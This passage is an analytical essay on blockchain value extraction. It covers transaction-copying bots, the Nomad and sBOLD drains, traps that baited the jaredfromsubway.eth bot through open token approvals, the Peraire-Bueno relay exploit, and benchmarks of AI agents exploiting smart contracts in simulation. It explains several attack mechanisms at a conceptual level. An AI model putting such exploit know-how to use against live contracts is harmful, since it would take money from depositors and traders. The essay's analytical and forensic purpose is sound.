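Both studies assume that the copier always wins. In the 2021 replay, the copier outbids the original by one wei, the smallest unit of ether, and neither the victim nor any other bot responds. In practice, rival bots would bid away much of the profit.

The copier in APE is a miner, so it chooses the order of transactions and does not need to outbid anyone. But each miner produced only a fraction of Ethereum's blocks, and the study counts opportunities in all of them. The $148.96 million total for Ethereum is therefore closer to what all miners together could have taken than to what one copier could have earned.

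The replay copier also sees transactions that most bots could not have seen at the time. In the 2021 replay, 6,685 copyable transactions worth $3.63 million had gone to miners privately. In the APE data, 12 of the 29 transactions from known attacks were by self-described "whitehats", who exploit a flaw to return the money. Ten of those 12 seem to have been sent privately, so a live copier would have needed access to the private channel to intercept them.

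Qin and colleagues also tested their simple method live for a week in the summer of 2021, without submitting any copies. Their program tested 8.2 million pending transactions and found 166 that it could have copied. The ledger for that week contains 576 copyable transactions that paid an ordinary fee, more than three times as many. The researchers attribute the gap to their computer's limited connections to the rest of the network. Another likely reason is that the historical replay ran each copy after all the earlier transactions in the same block, while the live program could test only against the last completed block, so it would have missed any opportunity that depended on another pending transaction.

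Adding up a year of copies is also a problem because each simulated theft leaves the rest of history unchanged, so the owner of the flawed contract keeps using it after losing everything. In reality, people would have noticed the first large theft and changed their contracts. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their victims do not know about APE and could defend themselves if they did. For example, a trader could split a trade into several transactions so that no single one is worth copying, but this risks completing only part of the trade.

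Some choices in the APE study lower its estimate. Selling a large amount of tokens for ether in one step pushes down their price, so the largest simulated theft, $20.25 million, was smaller than the real one. APE also can't copy strategies that need several transactions. These limits affect the estimate much less than the assumption that one copier always gets in ahead of its competitors.

Neither study measures how often bots actually copied each other. If a bot had successfully copied a transaction, the original would normally have failed, and the replay would have found nothing to copy at that point. However, the copy could appear among the copyable transactions, and it cannot be distinguished from an original using the ledger alone. The replays therefore mainly show how much profit bots failed to capture by copying. The amount was large, which suggests that bots copied each other less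 thoroughly than they could have.

### The Nomad crowd

The best-known case of live copying, the 2022 attack on the Nomad bridge, required no special software. A bridge lets people move tokens from one blockchain to another by locking them in a contract on the first. A faulty update that year led Nomad's contract to accept withdrawal requests without proof that the person asking was entitled to the tokens. On 1 August someone noticed and withdrew a large sum. Others found the transaction on the ledger, replaced the recipient's address with their own and sent it again. Within hours, people using hundreds of addresses had emptied the bridge of roughly $190 million.

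The exchange Coinbase later analysed the incident and classed 88 percent of the addresses as copycats, which together took about $88 million. There may have been fewer people than addresses. Even so, the original thieves could not keep the method to themselves, and people with little technical knowledge could use it.

Speed was less important than in an imitation attack, because the copies only had to arrive before the money ran out and did not have to replace the original. Publishing the transactions a few seconds late would have made no difference, though a delay of an hour might have reduced the number of copycats. Transparency also made it easier to identify people who wanted to help. Some participants said they had taken tokens to keep them from thieves, and Nomad got back more than $30 million after it published an address for returns and offered a reward.

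### Copying bots at the sBOLD vault

By November 2026, bots could do in minutes what had taken the Nomad crowd hours. The asset manager K3 Capital ran a vault called sBOLD, where people deposited BOLD, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, to earn a return. The vault calculated the value of its shares without counting small amounts of one type of collateral. An attacker could therefore buy shares cheaply, convert the uncounted collateral into BOLD, which the vault did count, and redeem them at a higher price.

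The blockchain data firm Bitquery reconstructed the attack, and CoinLab's *K3 Capital sBOLD hack* (2026) summarises its timeline. On 18 November, 97 transactions removed about $3.42 million between 7:25 and 7:33 a.m. New York time. The security company Blockaid issued a public alert at 7:50, and K3 Capital announced at 8:08 that it had paused the contracts. Molly White notes in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* that the pause came "well after the money was gone".

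Bitquery attributes part of the sBOLD drain to bots that copied profitable transactions, according to CoinLab's *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026). Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026), citing the same investigation, reports that one copying bot took $1.91 million, or 56 percent of the total. The wallet behind the original exploit and another wallet it had funded received about $520,000. If these figures are comparable, roughly $1 million went to others.

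The copying bot kept only part of its share, because bots competing for position paid block builders about $1.78 million in total. That was more than half of what left the vault, and bids for a single block reached 44 ether. Radar Digital, citing K3 Capital's own report, says the builders passed nearly all of this on to the validators' fee recipients. There is no evidence that builders or validators deliberately took part in the theft. They ran the auction as usual, and the thieves' bids were the highest.

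It is unclear how often bots copied pending thefts in the mempool and how often they copied completed ones. The drain lasted about 40 blocks, so bots had time to read one theft from the ledger and carry out another. They probably copied both kinds, since they would also have needed to outbid one another within a block.

The analysts took longer to understand the flaw than the bots took to exploit it. Blockaid's alert counted about 34 transactions and described attackers liquidating their own loans. Bitquery later found no such liquidations. A bot could copy the attack without understanding the flaw, because it only had to check whether its balance would rise. The vault's defenders had to know which contract was at fault and have the authority to stop it.

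The copycats probably did not add much to the depositors' losses, because the original attacker had another half hour before the pause and would probably have emptied the vault alone. But the copying may have made the money harder to recover. K3 Capital offered a reward of 15 percent of whatever the attackers returned, and a single thief who accepted could have given back nearly everything. The bots had paid out more than half the money in fees and no longer held it.

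### Interceptions and rescues

A bot that copies a theft takes the money before the thief can. In September 2026, a bot known as Yoink intercepted $7.7 million from an attacker this way. In a similar case, Makina Finance lost 1,299 ether, about $4.13 million, to an exploit. *Explosive truth behind crypto bots that front-run thieves to “save” funds* reports that the attacker broadcast the draining transaction to the public mempool, where a block builder saw it and front-ran it. The attacker's transaction failed, and the builder ended up with most of the money.

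Victims are more likely to recover their money after an interception than after an ordinary theft, if the new holder is willing to return it. Unlike the thief, a builder or long-established searcher may have a business to protect and a reason to negotiate. But the holder decides how much to return and when, and a holder who keeps the money has done what the thief tried to do.

Qin and colleagues propose making such rescues routine. Validators would run something like APE on every incoming transaction, carry out any theft themselves before the thief could, and refund the victim in return for a reward. The proposal is plausible, since APE could have copied 13 known attacks on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain in their historical data. The flaw doesn't have to be known in advance, because the system copies the method from the thief's own transaction.

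The proposal has two weaknesses. First, a careful thief will send the transaction privately, so the rescuer must be one of the few companies that can read it, and the victim must trust that company not to keep the money. Second, if honest and dishonest bots find the same theft, the honest bot has to bid as much as the others to win the auction, and it can return only what remains after the fee. At sBOLD, a rescuer that won every block might have recovered less than half of the deposits, unless the validators also agreed to give back their fees.

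### Did a blog post create the trade?

The cases so far involve copying particular transactions, but traders can also copy a whole strategy. Daian's team uses this kind of copying to explain why most of the bots that were profitable in 2019 had arrived soon after its August 2017 blog post.

The market was changing quickly at the same time. Daian and colleagues mention the "ICO boom", in which new ventures raised about $12 billion by selling tokens. The boom gave people thousands of new tokens to trade, often on slow exchanges and through software they barely understood. Ether's price more than quadrupled between August 2017 and January 2018. More trades and more mistakes would have attracted arbitrage bots in late 2017 even if nobody had written about the bots.

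The choice of bots also exaggerates the pattern, because a list of bots that were profitable in 2019 leaves out those that started early and gave up. In a young market where competitors come and go, most survivors will have arrived fairly recently, regardless of what anyone published. The important part of the claim is therefore that the newcomers arrived shortly after the post, not just after it.

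The ledger could help separate these explanations, since it shows when each bot's contract first traded and the daily trading volume. If the post was responsible, new bots should have appeared within weeks, mainly on the exchange it described, and in greater numbers than the growth in trading would predict. Their numbers should have risen with trading on every exchange if the market was responsible. A match between the post's method and the new bots' compiled code would be stronger evidence of copying. Without such a comparison, it seems most likely that the post sped up the arrival of bots that would have come anyway, because the profits were large and visible and spotting the opportunity did not require rare insight.

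The 2019 paper offers a cleaner test because Daian and colleagues released much more with it: hundreds of gigabytes of data, a website that displayed priority gas auctions in real time, and the code of their own original arbitrage bot. Researchers could search the ledger for contracts that resemble that code. Finding many would show that people had copied it, but not how much business they took from existing bots.

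Strategies usually spread over weeks, through explanations such as the blog post, but an imitation bot can copy a single transaction in a fraction of a second because it needs no explanation.

### Old exploits as tests for AI agents

Explanations of past thefts are also useful to AI agents. A tester can make a private copy of a blockchain as it was just before a known exploit, give an agent the vulnerable contract, and let it try to take the money without anyone losing anything. An attempt succeeds if the agent's balance rises, which is similar to the scoring in the replay experiments. But the task is much harder because the agent has to find the flaw itself, while APE cannot invent an attack and needs somebody else's transaction as a template.

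Anthropic's SCONE-bench (2025) contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models between them succeeded on 207 of the contracts, with simulated thefts of $550.1 million. The models may have remembered some of these exploits from their training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after March 2025. The models succeeded on 19 of these, with simulated thefts of $4.6 million, which suggests they were doing more than repeating published attacks.

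A further experiment tested two agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, so the agents had no past exploit to copy. They found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. Running the cheaper agent, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476. The margin was tiny, but an attacker's costs fall as models become cheaper and better, and the contracts are already public.

EVMbench (2026), from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests whether agents can find flaws in contracts, repair them without breaking the contract, and exploit them. Human auditors had reported most of the flaws, so the results help in judging whether public archives favour attack or defence. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72.2 percent of the exploit tasks, compared with 31.9 percent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did less well at finding and repairing flaws. One reason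 is that a defender has to find every serious flaw and cannot easily tell when none are left, while an attacker needs only one method that works and knows at once when it has succeeded. Both benchmarks predate the strongest current models, so their scores probably understate what agents can now do.

Defenders can run an agent on a contract before anyone deposits money in it, while an attacker usually has to wait until the contract is on the blockchain. The scores do not measure this advantage. It lets a developer use the record of past thefts to test a contract without putting anyone's money at risk. Contracts already in use are harder to protect because their code is public and often cannot be changed, and sometimes nobody can contact the owner.

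## Bots exploited through their own visible habits

A rival who studies thousands of a bot's trades can learn more than one who copies a single trade, which shows only that the trade was profitable. The rival can work out what the bot will do next, and then trade before it does or set a trap.

The ledger preserves the circumstances of every trade, so anyone can reconstruct the prices in each pool when a bot acted and find similar moments when it did nothing. From enough of these cases, a rival can estimate the bot's decision rule, including which tokens it will accept and how small a profit it will trade for. The compiled code of the bot's smart contract also reveals some of what the bot can do, although the program that chooses the trades usually runs on the searcher's own computer. If the records leave a question open, the rival can create an opportunity and see whether the bot takes it.

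A trading bot will keep taking the same bait until the searcher who runs it notices and changes the program. Human traders have habits too, but they can question an offer that looks unusually good.

### Three wallets on a two-minute loop

In the smallest and clearest case, three wallets on Base appear to have been running a script in early 2025. About every two minutes, one of them spent a similar amount of ether on a token, and the cycle repeated more than 230 times. Base has no public mempool, because a single operator orders transactions and keeps the queue private. A bot still bought the same tokens just before the wallets did and sold them just after.

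Heimbach and colleagues list three consecutive cycles. The bot started with 0.000688 ether, reinvested its proceeds in each new attack, and had 0.000819 ether about four minutes later. The 19 percent gain was worth well under a dollar.

They conclude that the bot was predicting the trades, because it always placed its own in neighbouring blocks, and a bot that could see a pending order would normally trade much closer to it. Another bot on Base did trade that closely in August 2023, when a software fault was exposing pending transactions. The two cases allow a rough comparison between knowing a trader's habits and seeing the order itself.

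| | Pending orders exposed, 2023 | Habits only, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | 202 | 239 |
| Success rate | 99% | 51% |
| Profit before fees | $1,885 | $206 |

Attacks that predicted a bot's order from its habits earned, on average, about a tenth as much as attacks that saw the order itself. The victims and market conditions were different, so the exact ratio means little, but it makes sense that an attacker would earn less by guessing an order than by seeing it.

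The wallets bought a different token each time, so the bot could not have predicted the next token from their timing and usual amount alone. It must have used some other signal, perhaps the appearance of a new pool.

Two more bots, which probably belong to one operator, carried out 1,448 attacks on Base in the spring of 2026. Their victims also traded in regular patterns, but less rigidly. Both bots closely matched the fees their victims offered, even when a victim chose an unusual one, which would be hard to predict from the victim's habits alone. Heimbach and colleagues therefore say the bots may have been able to see some pending transactions.

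### The career of jaredfromsubway.eth

A searcher using the name jaredfromsubway.eth operates the best-known sandwich bot on Ethereum. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) dates the bot's first attacks to early 2023 and reports that the operator was at one point the largest daily buyer of gas on the network. The operator moved to a second contract in August 2024. The two contracts have made 6.4 million transactions in total, according to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* attributes an estimated 70 percent of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum to the bot but gives no method for the estimate.

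Few trading bots have had as much publicity as this one. A widely used block explorer labels its contracts by name, and news sites have explained to their readers how the bot takes their money. This publicity doesn't seem to have restrained it, which suggests that publicity alone is not enough to restrain searchers.

There is no sign that it did. In May 2026, after more than three years of attention, the bot sandwiched a small trade by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum and probably the most famous person it could have targeted. It committed more than $1.14 million to get ahead of a trade worth a few dollars. The program presumably had no way to recognize the victim, but the operator could have set it to avoid such people and either never thought of this or didn't care.

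The bot did change its methods. Flashbots' *The State of Sandwich Attacks*, an unfinished research note, reports that detection of sandwich attacks dropped after the move to the second contract because the bot had begun to rely more on other people's trades to move prices. The operator may have wanted to avoid detection or may have found a cheaper way to attack, and neither would be a sign of restraint.

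This makes the decline in Ethereum sandwich attacks since late 2024 harder to interpret. Heimbach and colleagues list the ten busiest attackers of public trades in their data, and the second contract is not among them, although it was active for almost two of the three years they studied. If it carried out close to 70 percent of attacks in that time, their filters must have excluded most of its activity, perhaps because its new style did not fit their definition.

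*When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on Flashbots' forum, quotes totals from EigenPhi's dashboard for 30 days in early 2026. Dividing the total profit by the average profit gives about 62,000 attacks, or about 2,000 a day, which is no lower than the number of sandwiched trades that Mancino and Rezzoli found in December 2024. The dashboard may count some trades that were not attacks, but its figures are further evidence that the true decline was probably smaller than the one Heimbach and colleagues measured.

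Fame posed little risk to the operator because nobody has publicly tied the name to a legal person. In a 2023 interview, a representative said the bot had no public social media accounts.

### Bait for bots

A trap can cost a searcher money even if nobody knows the searcher's name. In 2021 a developer called CodeForcer published Salmonella, a token contract that drained money from bots trying to sandwich trades in the token. Protos' *Explained* reports that the bots and their owners seemed able to adapt.

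It does not describe how they adapted, but one obvious defence is to simulate each trade and make it only if the bot would end up with more money. Many bots seem to do something like this. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* describes a sandwich in March 2026 that used a token with a 90 percent charge on every trade. The bot spent 9.6481 ether on the token and got 9.6487 back, so the charge did not cause it a loss.

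The trap that caught jaredfromsubway.eth on 20 June 2026 would have passed such a test, because the bot did make money on each trade. The weakness was in the approvals it gave. A contract can take tokens from an account only if the owner has approved it to take up to a stated amount, and the approval lasts until the contract uses it up or the owner cancels it. Most of the bot's trades needed no approval. When one did, the bot approved the unfamiliar contract and assumed, without checking, that the trade would use up the approval.

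The attacker built a false market of imitation tokens and pools, with prices that seemed to offer arbitrage. In one early trade, the bot put in 0.602 ether and received 0.603. At first, the bait contracts used up the bot's approvals to transfer its tokens, as a legitimate contract would. Later contracts still let the bot profit but left the approvals open. The amounts grew from about 0.007 ether to 92.16 ether per contract, and Blockaid counted 423 approvals in 42 transactions. The attacker then used 66 contracts at once to take everything the open approvals allowed, which required no further action from the bot.

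Accounts differ on how long this took. The Block describes several weeks of preparation, while Protos, citing the developer Banteg, says the attacker lured the bot over 97 blocks, or about 20 minutes. The block numbers in two independent reconstructions, BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) and CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, match neither account. They place the bot's first trade in the false market 6,271 blocks before the theft, or about 21 hours. The attacker may well have planned for weeks, but the bot made that first trade one block after the attacker began setting up the market.

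None of these reconstructions establishes how the attacker learned of the bot's careless habit. The ledger is the most likely source, because it would have contained the bot's earlier approvals, including any it had failed to cancel. It also showed the bot's balance, so the attacker knew how much there was to gain. The attacker could also have discovered the habit by testing the bot, and the small early trades confirmed that it would respond as expected.

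The same information was available to the operator. The dangerous permissions were open on the public ledger for 35 to 55 minutes; reconstructions differ on when they began to accumulate. Blockaid had flagged the attacker's contracts as malicious before the theft. Neither helped, because the bot did not check such warnings and apparently nobody was watching its approvals.

### Seven and a half million dollars or fifteen

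The loss was almost certainly roughly $7.5 million, the lower of two reported figures. Blockaid traced 1,474.58 ether, 2,870,573 USDC and 2,035,760 USDT to the attacker in a single transaction (USDC and USDT are tokens worth about a dollar each). CertiK independently reached the same total.

The $15 million figure came from an account on X that used the bot's name and offered a $1 million reward for the return of the money. The Block found that the account had changed its username eight times and had a history of promoting tokens, and concluded that it was probably an impersonator. No security firm had traced a loss above about $7.5 million. BlockSec listed $15 million in its summary table, but it found $7.5 million in its own analysis and attributed the rest to "jaredFromSubway's claim".

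The real operator sent the attacker a message through the blockchain from the bot's address. It began "Well played" and asked for 2,150 ether within 48 hours. This was about half of the amount Blockaid and CertiK had traced. The address's signature authenticated the message, but nothing tied the account on X to the bot.

Either figure is far more than sandwich attacks were earning by then. EigenPhi's dashboard showed $4.7 million in profit for all sandwich bots on Ethereum over those 30 days in early 2026, but three trades with wrongly calculated profits made up 99 percent of it. In one, the victim had spent $1.44, but the dashboard showed a profit of $1.79 million because it had misread the token with the 90 percent charge. The bot's actual profit was about zero. Without the three errors, the average attack earned less than a dollar, and all the bots together made roughly $50,000 in the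 month.

At that rate, all the sandwich bots on Ethereum together would need more than ten years to earn what this one lost in a single transaction. That comparison relies on only one month of data, and the bot also earned money from arbitrage. It had earned much more in earlier years. Protos' *Explained*, written well before the theft, estimated that it had already taken at least 4,700 ether from its victims, then worth $7.7 million.

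### Positions that reveal the next trade

A trader with no habits can still be predictable if a rule determines their next trade. Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, lets people take leveraged positions, which are bets funded largely with borrowed money. If the price moves far enough against a position, the exchange closes it by force. Each address's positions are public, so anyone can estimate when that will happen.

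This is close to what Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled, where rivals know that a large trader will have to sell. They would expect the rivals to push the price towards the point of forced closure and then profit from the rebound. But a spike that closes a large position is weak evidence that anyone caused it deliberately, because prices in a volatile market pass through many such points by chance, and people mostly notice when somebody loses a fortune. Hyperliquid illustrates the model well, but a better test would be to find the same addresses trading just before many such closures and reversing just after, or to show that public positions fare worse than equally large ones on exchanges that keep them private.

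### Predation as discipline

jaredfromsubway.eth lost far more money to the theft in June 2026 than it had to publicity. One of the bot's victims called the attacker "our Robin Hood in a White Hat" in a message sent through the blockchain. Visibility may discipline bots after all, though in an unexpected way, if rivals can learn a harmful bot's habits from the public record and take its money.

A bot that sandwiches any token the moment an order appears has to interact with contracts that nobody has vetted and keep a large balance ready. Blockaid points out that a trading firm with a short list of approved tokens and tight permission limits is harder to bait. Sandwich bots may therefore be more exposed to traps than most traders, which would make sandwiching somewhat less attractive as a business.

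The bot lost its money because it handled permissions carelessly, not because it had sandwiched other traders. The false market offered it arbitrage, the less harmful part of its business, so a bot that did only arbitrage would have lost money the same way if it had the same habit. A more careful sandwich bot would have lost nothing. Blockaid warns that many market makers and trading firms grant similar permissions. It sells a product that blocks such permissions, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the three independent reconstructions agree on the flaw.

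BlockSec advises operators to check after each trade that the contract has used up its permission, and to cancel whatever is left. This repair also wouldn't stop a bot from sandwiching people as before. The reconstructions end with the theft and its proceeds, so they don't show whether the operator learned any larger lesson.

The owners of the wallets on Base also lost money because of a visible habit, trading on a schedule, though nothing suggests that they had harmed anyone. They could have avoided the losses by trading less regularly.

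Salmonella came closer to disciplining harmful bots, because CodeForcer aimed it specifically at sandwich bots. A trap that only a sandwich attack can trigger makes such attacks more expensive. But searchers can read the trap's code and record as easily as its maker can read theirs, so each design is likely to work only until they learn to recognise it.

The attack compensated no one, although one might expect discipline to do so. Some people who said the bot had sandwiched them asked the attacker to pay them back. CertiK traced 3,000 ether to Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from, and found that the attacker had exchanged another 1,422 ether for a dollar token that was still in a wallet. Together, these sums account for nearly everything the attacker took.

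Predation also gives every bot operator a reason to make their bot harder to read. Searchers who fear traps and honest traders who fear being predicted can vary a bot's timing, conceal more of its code or move it to new addresses. These measures would also make the bots harder for researchers to study.

The operator's message began "Well played" but went on to threaten "all available legal and law-enforcement remedies". The threat had some basis, since American prosecutors had charged the Peraire-Bueno brothers over an earlier trap for sandwich bots. To sue, however, the operator would probably have to give a court their name, which three years of public records had not revealed.

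## Reconstructing incidents and bringing them to court

The operator of jaredfromsubway.eth could show a court exactly how the attacker took $7.5 million, because every step is on the ledger. To win, the operator would also have to establish who the attacker was and which law they broke, and neither is on the ledger. Investigators have become very good at explaining how money moved, but they identify the people responsible much less often. American prosecutors have also lost two prominent cases in which they knew whom to charge.

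### Rebuilding an attack from its transactions

An investigator usually replays the attacker's transactions on a copy of the blockchain's state just before the incident, as in the copying experiments. This produces an execution trace, a complete list of the attack's low-level steps, including every contract the attacker used and every resulting transfer. The trace can be very long, and most of the work is deciding what the steps were for.

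Software now does part of this work. TracExp, a system described in *From Transactions to Exploits* (2026), converts a trace back into a readable program. The program counts as correct if it behaves like the original attack and moves the same assets when run under matching conditions. This is a demanding test of the mechanics, but TracExp does not look for the flaw that made the attack possible. *TraceLLM* (2025) uses a language model to compare the trace with the contracts' code, infer which addresses belong to the attacker and the victim, and write a report on the flaw. Such a report is an interpretation and can be wrong even when the trace is complete. The first public alert about the sBOLD theft described liquidations that had not happened.

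Investigators could sometimes start before the theft. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) covers 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. In 103 of them, the attacker put the attack contract on the blockchain some time before using it. Anyone could have read the contract in the meantime, but the researchers knew of no tool that could analyse it quickly enough. Victims were also slow to react once an attack had begun. Of the 87 that could pause their contracts in an emergency, 51 did so within 48 hours and only one within the first hour.

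### Seven bots on Ethereum

Investigators cannot tell from one reconstructed attack whether the same person carried out others from different addresses, so they try to find out by grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner. Heimbach and colleagues did this for the seven Ethereum bots that specialised in sandwiching private orders, though some of their clues are much stronger than others.

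Timing is the weakest clue. Six of the bots ran one after another, and each new one typically started within a week of the previous one stopping. Independent competitors would more often overlap. But a gap of more than half a year separated the second and third bots, which leaves only four such handovers. A new searcher might also enter a small market because a rival has just left it.

The bots' code is better evidence. Heimbach and colleagues took the compiled code of each contract, removed the data embedded in it, and listed every run of three consecutive instructions. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of runs found in both contracts by the number found in either:

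J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

They set the threshold at 75 percent, so two contracts with 100 different runs each would have to share at least 86 of them. This produced one group of three bots and another of four. The researchers then compared function selectors, short codes that identify the operations a contract offers, and the two groups merged into one.

Similar code suggests that two bots have a common origin, but not necessarily a common owner. A rival can copy a compiled contract because it is public, and a developer can sell the same bot to several customers.

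The deployment history is the strongest clue. A single address deployed contracts for six of the seven bots, which only someone with that address's private key could have done. The same address sent money to a second address, which deployed the seventh. This link is weaker, since people send each other money for many reasons, but the seventh bot's code also matched the others'. All of this is hard to explain unless the bots had one operator, or at least one developer who supplied several operators. If the bots' profits had ended up in the same place, that would help rule out separate operators.

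Operators can also keep an address and replace the code behind it. Two of the bots on Base were proxies, contracts that pass each request to a second contract, which the owner can replace. One had used 16 versions of its code and the other five. The ledger keeps old versions, so Heimbach and colleagues could compare them all. The two bots' code differed, but their selectors matched, and the same account had deployed both.

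### Nine bots on Tron

On Tron, eleven of the twelve persistent sandwich bots traded from ordinary accounts, so they had no contract code to compare. Heimbach and colleagues used other clues to attribute nine of the twelve to one operator.

Four of the nine have addresses that begin with the same four characters. Each character in an address can take 16 values, so the probability that three particular addresses would match the fourth's first four characters by chance is 16⁻¹², or about 1 in 280 trillion. This rules out coincidence, but a rival who wanted to blend in could have copied the prefix. Anyone can generate addresses until one has the desired beginning, which takes about 65,000 attempts for four characters and hardly any time on a computer.

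The funding is more convincing evidence. All nine bot accounts received their first money from the same wallet within 38 days in early 2025. That wallet paid only 15 addresses in total, so the shared source means much more than it would if the wallet had belonged to an exchange with thousands of customers.

No two of the nine bots ever attacked the same trading pool, although one would expect competing bots to target the same profitable pools. Heimbach and colleagues infer that the same operator ran them all. Separate operators who had agreed to divide the market would leave the same pattern, but then it would be strange for one small wallet to have funded them all.

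The grouping reduces twelve apparent attackers to four. Together, the nine grouped bots made 8,560 attacks, or 22 percent of those on Tron, which is fewer than either of the two largest bots made alone. Like the grouping on Ethereum, this one identifies an unnamed "entity", which could be a person, a company or a few friends.

### From an address to a person

To identify who is behind an address, investigators usually trace its funds to a business that knows who its customers are. A new address normally can't send a transaction until someone sends it currency to pay the fee. For 261 attackers' addresses, Zhou and colleagues therefore traced the first payment back to the address that sent it, then traced the first payment into that address, and continued until they reached a source they recognised.

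| Source of the attacker's first funds | Directly | Through other addresses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange run by a company | 40 | 88 | 128 (49%) |
| Mixer | 73 | 30 | 103 (39%) |
| Mining pool | 0 | 7 | 7 (3%) |
| Bridge from another blockchain | 3 | 2 | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown | – | – | 18 (7%) |

The 40 attackers who withdrew money directly from an exchange are the easiest to identify, because an exchange that checks its customers' identities should know who they are. (The paper's abstract gives 33, but its percentages fit 40.) The 88 indirect links are much less useful, because they connect the attacker to an exchange's customer who may have been the attacker or someone who once paid them. An investigator with full access to the exchanges' records could expect a direct lead to a name in about 15 percent of cases. Even a direct lead might not identify the attacker, since the customer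 may have used false documents or the exchange may be in a country that does not cooperate.

Mixers hide the movement of funds more effectively. Many people deposit equal amounts into a mixer such as Tornado Cash and later withdraw them to new addresses. The ledger shows the deposits and withdrawals but not which depositor made which withdrawal. Investigators can still guess from timing and amounts, particularly when few people are using the mixer, but such guesses are a poor basis for a criminal charge.

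Private channels leave another gap because they can make a transaction's sender harder to locate. When a transaction spreads through the public network, other computers may record where it first appeared. If it went straight to a private service, only that service could have such a record, and an investigator would need its cooperation or a court order to get it. At least 18 of the incidents that Zhou and colleagues studied went through Flashbots' private route, the first in July 2021.

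Investigators can sometimes name a culprit whom no court can reach. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) attributes about 66 percent of the money stolen in the first half of 2026 to groups linked to North Korea. Even if that is right, the thieves are unlikely to face trial.

### How often victims recover their money

The share of stolen money that victims recover is a rough measure of how much tracing helps them. Sypalo and Syrotin (2026), in *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, counted 224 thefts in the first half of 2026, with losses of about $1.32 billion. They recorded recoveries in 16 of these thefts, amounting to 10.86 percent of the money stolen. A year earlier, there were recoveries in 5 of 119 thefts, amounting to 4.6 percent. They suggest that faster disclosure helped, since the average time before a theft became public fell from 37 hours to 18, but acknowledge that their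 data cannot establish this.

A single case may account for most of the improvement. After thieves took about $290 million from Kelp DAO, a council with emergency powers over the Arbitrum network moved $71 million of it out of their control. If Sypalo and Syrotin included this money, it makes up about half of everything recovered in the period, and the recovery rate without it would be around 5.5 percent. The money was still frozen when they published, so the victims did not yet have it. The council could act without knowing who the thieves were because it could see where the money was and had the power to move it.

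Estimates of the recovery rate also vary by source. TRM Labs put losses for the same six months at $972 million from 207 thefts. Sypalo and Syrotin include one phishing theft of about $280 million, which would explain most of the difference if TRM Labs left it out. The same recoveries would be about 15 percent of the smaller total. A Blockaid study of 60 attacks worth $1.18 billion found a much lower rate, with victims getting back only 0.8 percent, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies*. The thieves had moved the money in a median of 17 minutes. All three companies sell security or tracing services, and they chose different incidents and probably different definitions of recovery, but all of their figures show that most of the stolen money was not recovered.

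I would expect arrests to be rarer still, but neither TRM Labs nor Sypalo and Syrotin count them.

Victims can send a message to a thief they cannot find, because a transaction can carry text to any address. *Talking Transactions* (2025) sorted such messages on Ethereum by strategy and counted the replies.

| Strategy | Messages | Replies | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a compromise | 485 | 95 | 19.6% |
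| Offering a reward | 245 | 39 | 15.9% |
| Pleading | 287 | 21 | 7.3% |
| Threatening exposure or legal action | 599 | 32 | 5.3% |

Threats were the most common approach and the least successful. *Talking Transactions* attributes this to weak law enforcement, which is plausible, since a victim who knows only a thief's blockchain address can't carry out a threat to expose them. But the comparison probably makes negotiation look more effective than it is. People tend to discuss terms with a thief who has already answered, so some of the negotiating messages may have followed a reply rather than prompted it. A thief who replies also may not return the money.

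A threat can work when the thief believes it. In October 2026, someone took about $3.8 million from Near Intents, a service for swapping tokens between blockchains. The company announced, "We have identified you, sir." White reports in *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* that the attacker returned everything the next day with an apology, and the company ended its investigation. The company may have been bluffing, but the attacker evidently believed it. Other thieves bargain without being identified. In three cases in early 2026, according to Sypalo and Syrotin, attackers kept about 10 percent as a bounty and returned the rest.

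These figures all concern thefts. The figures for sandwich attacks would probably be much lower, because a typical attack takes a few dollars and nobody would pay an investigator to trace it.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They ran Ethereum validators with MEV-Boost, the software most validators use to obtain blocks from builders.

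MEV-Boost depends on keeping a block's contents secret until the validator has committed to it. Otherwise, the validator could read the searchers' trades and replace them with its own. The builder therefore sends the block to a relay, which shows the validator only a header summarizing it. After the validator signs the header, the relay releases the block.

The brothers placed eight bait transactions, and sandwich bots built attacks around them. When one of the brothers' validators was due to propose a block, it signed a header with false entries. The relay did not check those entries and released the block's contents. The brothers could then rearrange the trades so that the bots bought tokens as planned but could not sell them at a profit. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that prosecutors at trial gave the example of a bot that had exchanged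 $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

Ethereum slashed the validator for breaking the protocol's one clear rule by signing two conflicting blocks. The penalty was far too small to matter, since the validator could lose at most its deposit of 32 ether, then worth less than $60,000.

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception) and related conspiracies, including money laundering. They called the case the first of its kind. Their evidence went well beyond the ledger. They alleged that the brothers had planned the scheme for months, and the indictment cited online searches about fraud and money laundering laws. According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), the brothers had also reported a different flaw in the system under the name "Low Carb Crusader" shortly after taking the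 money.

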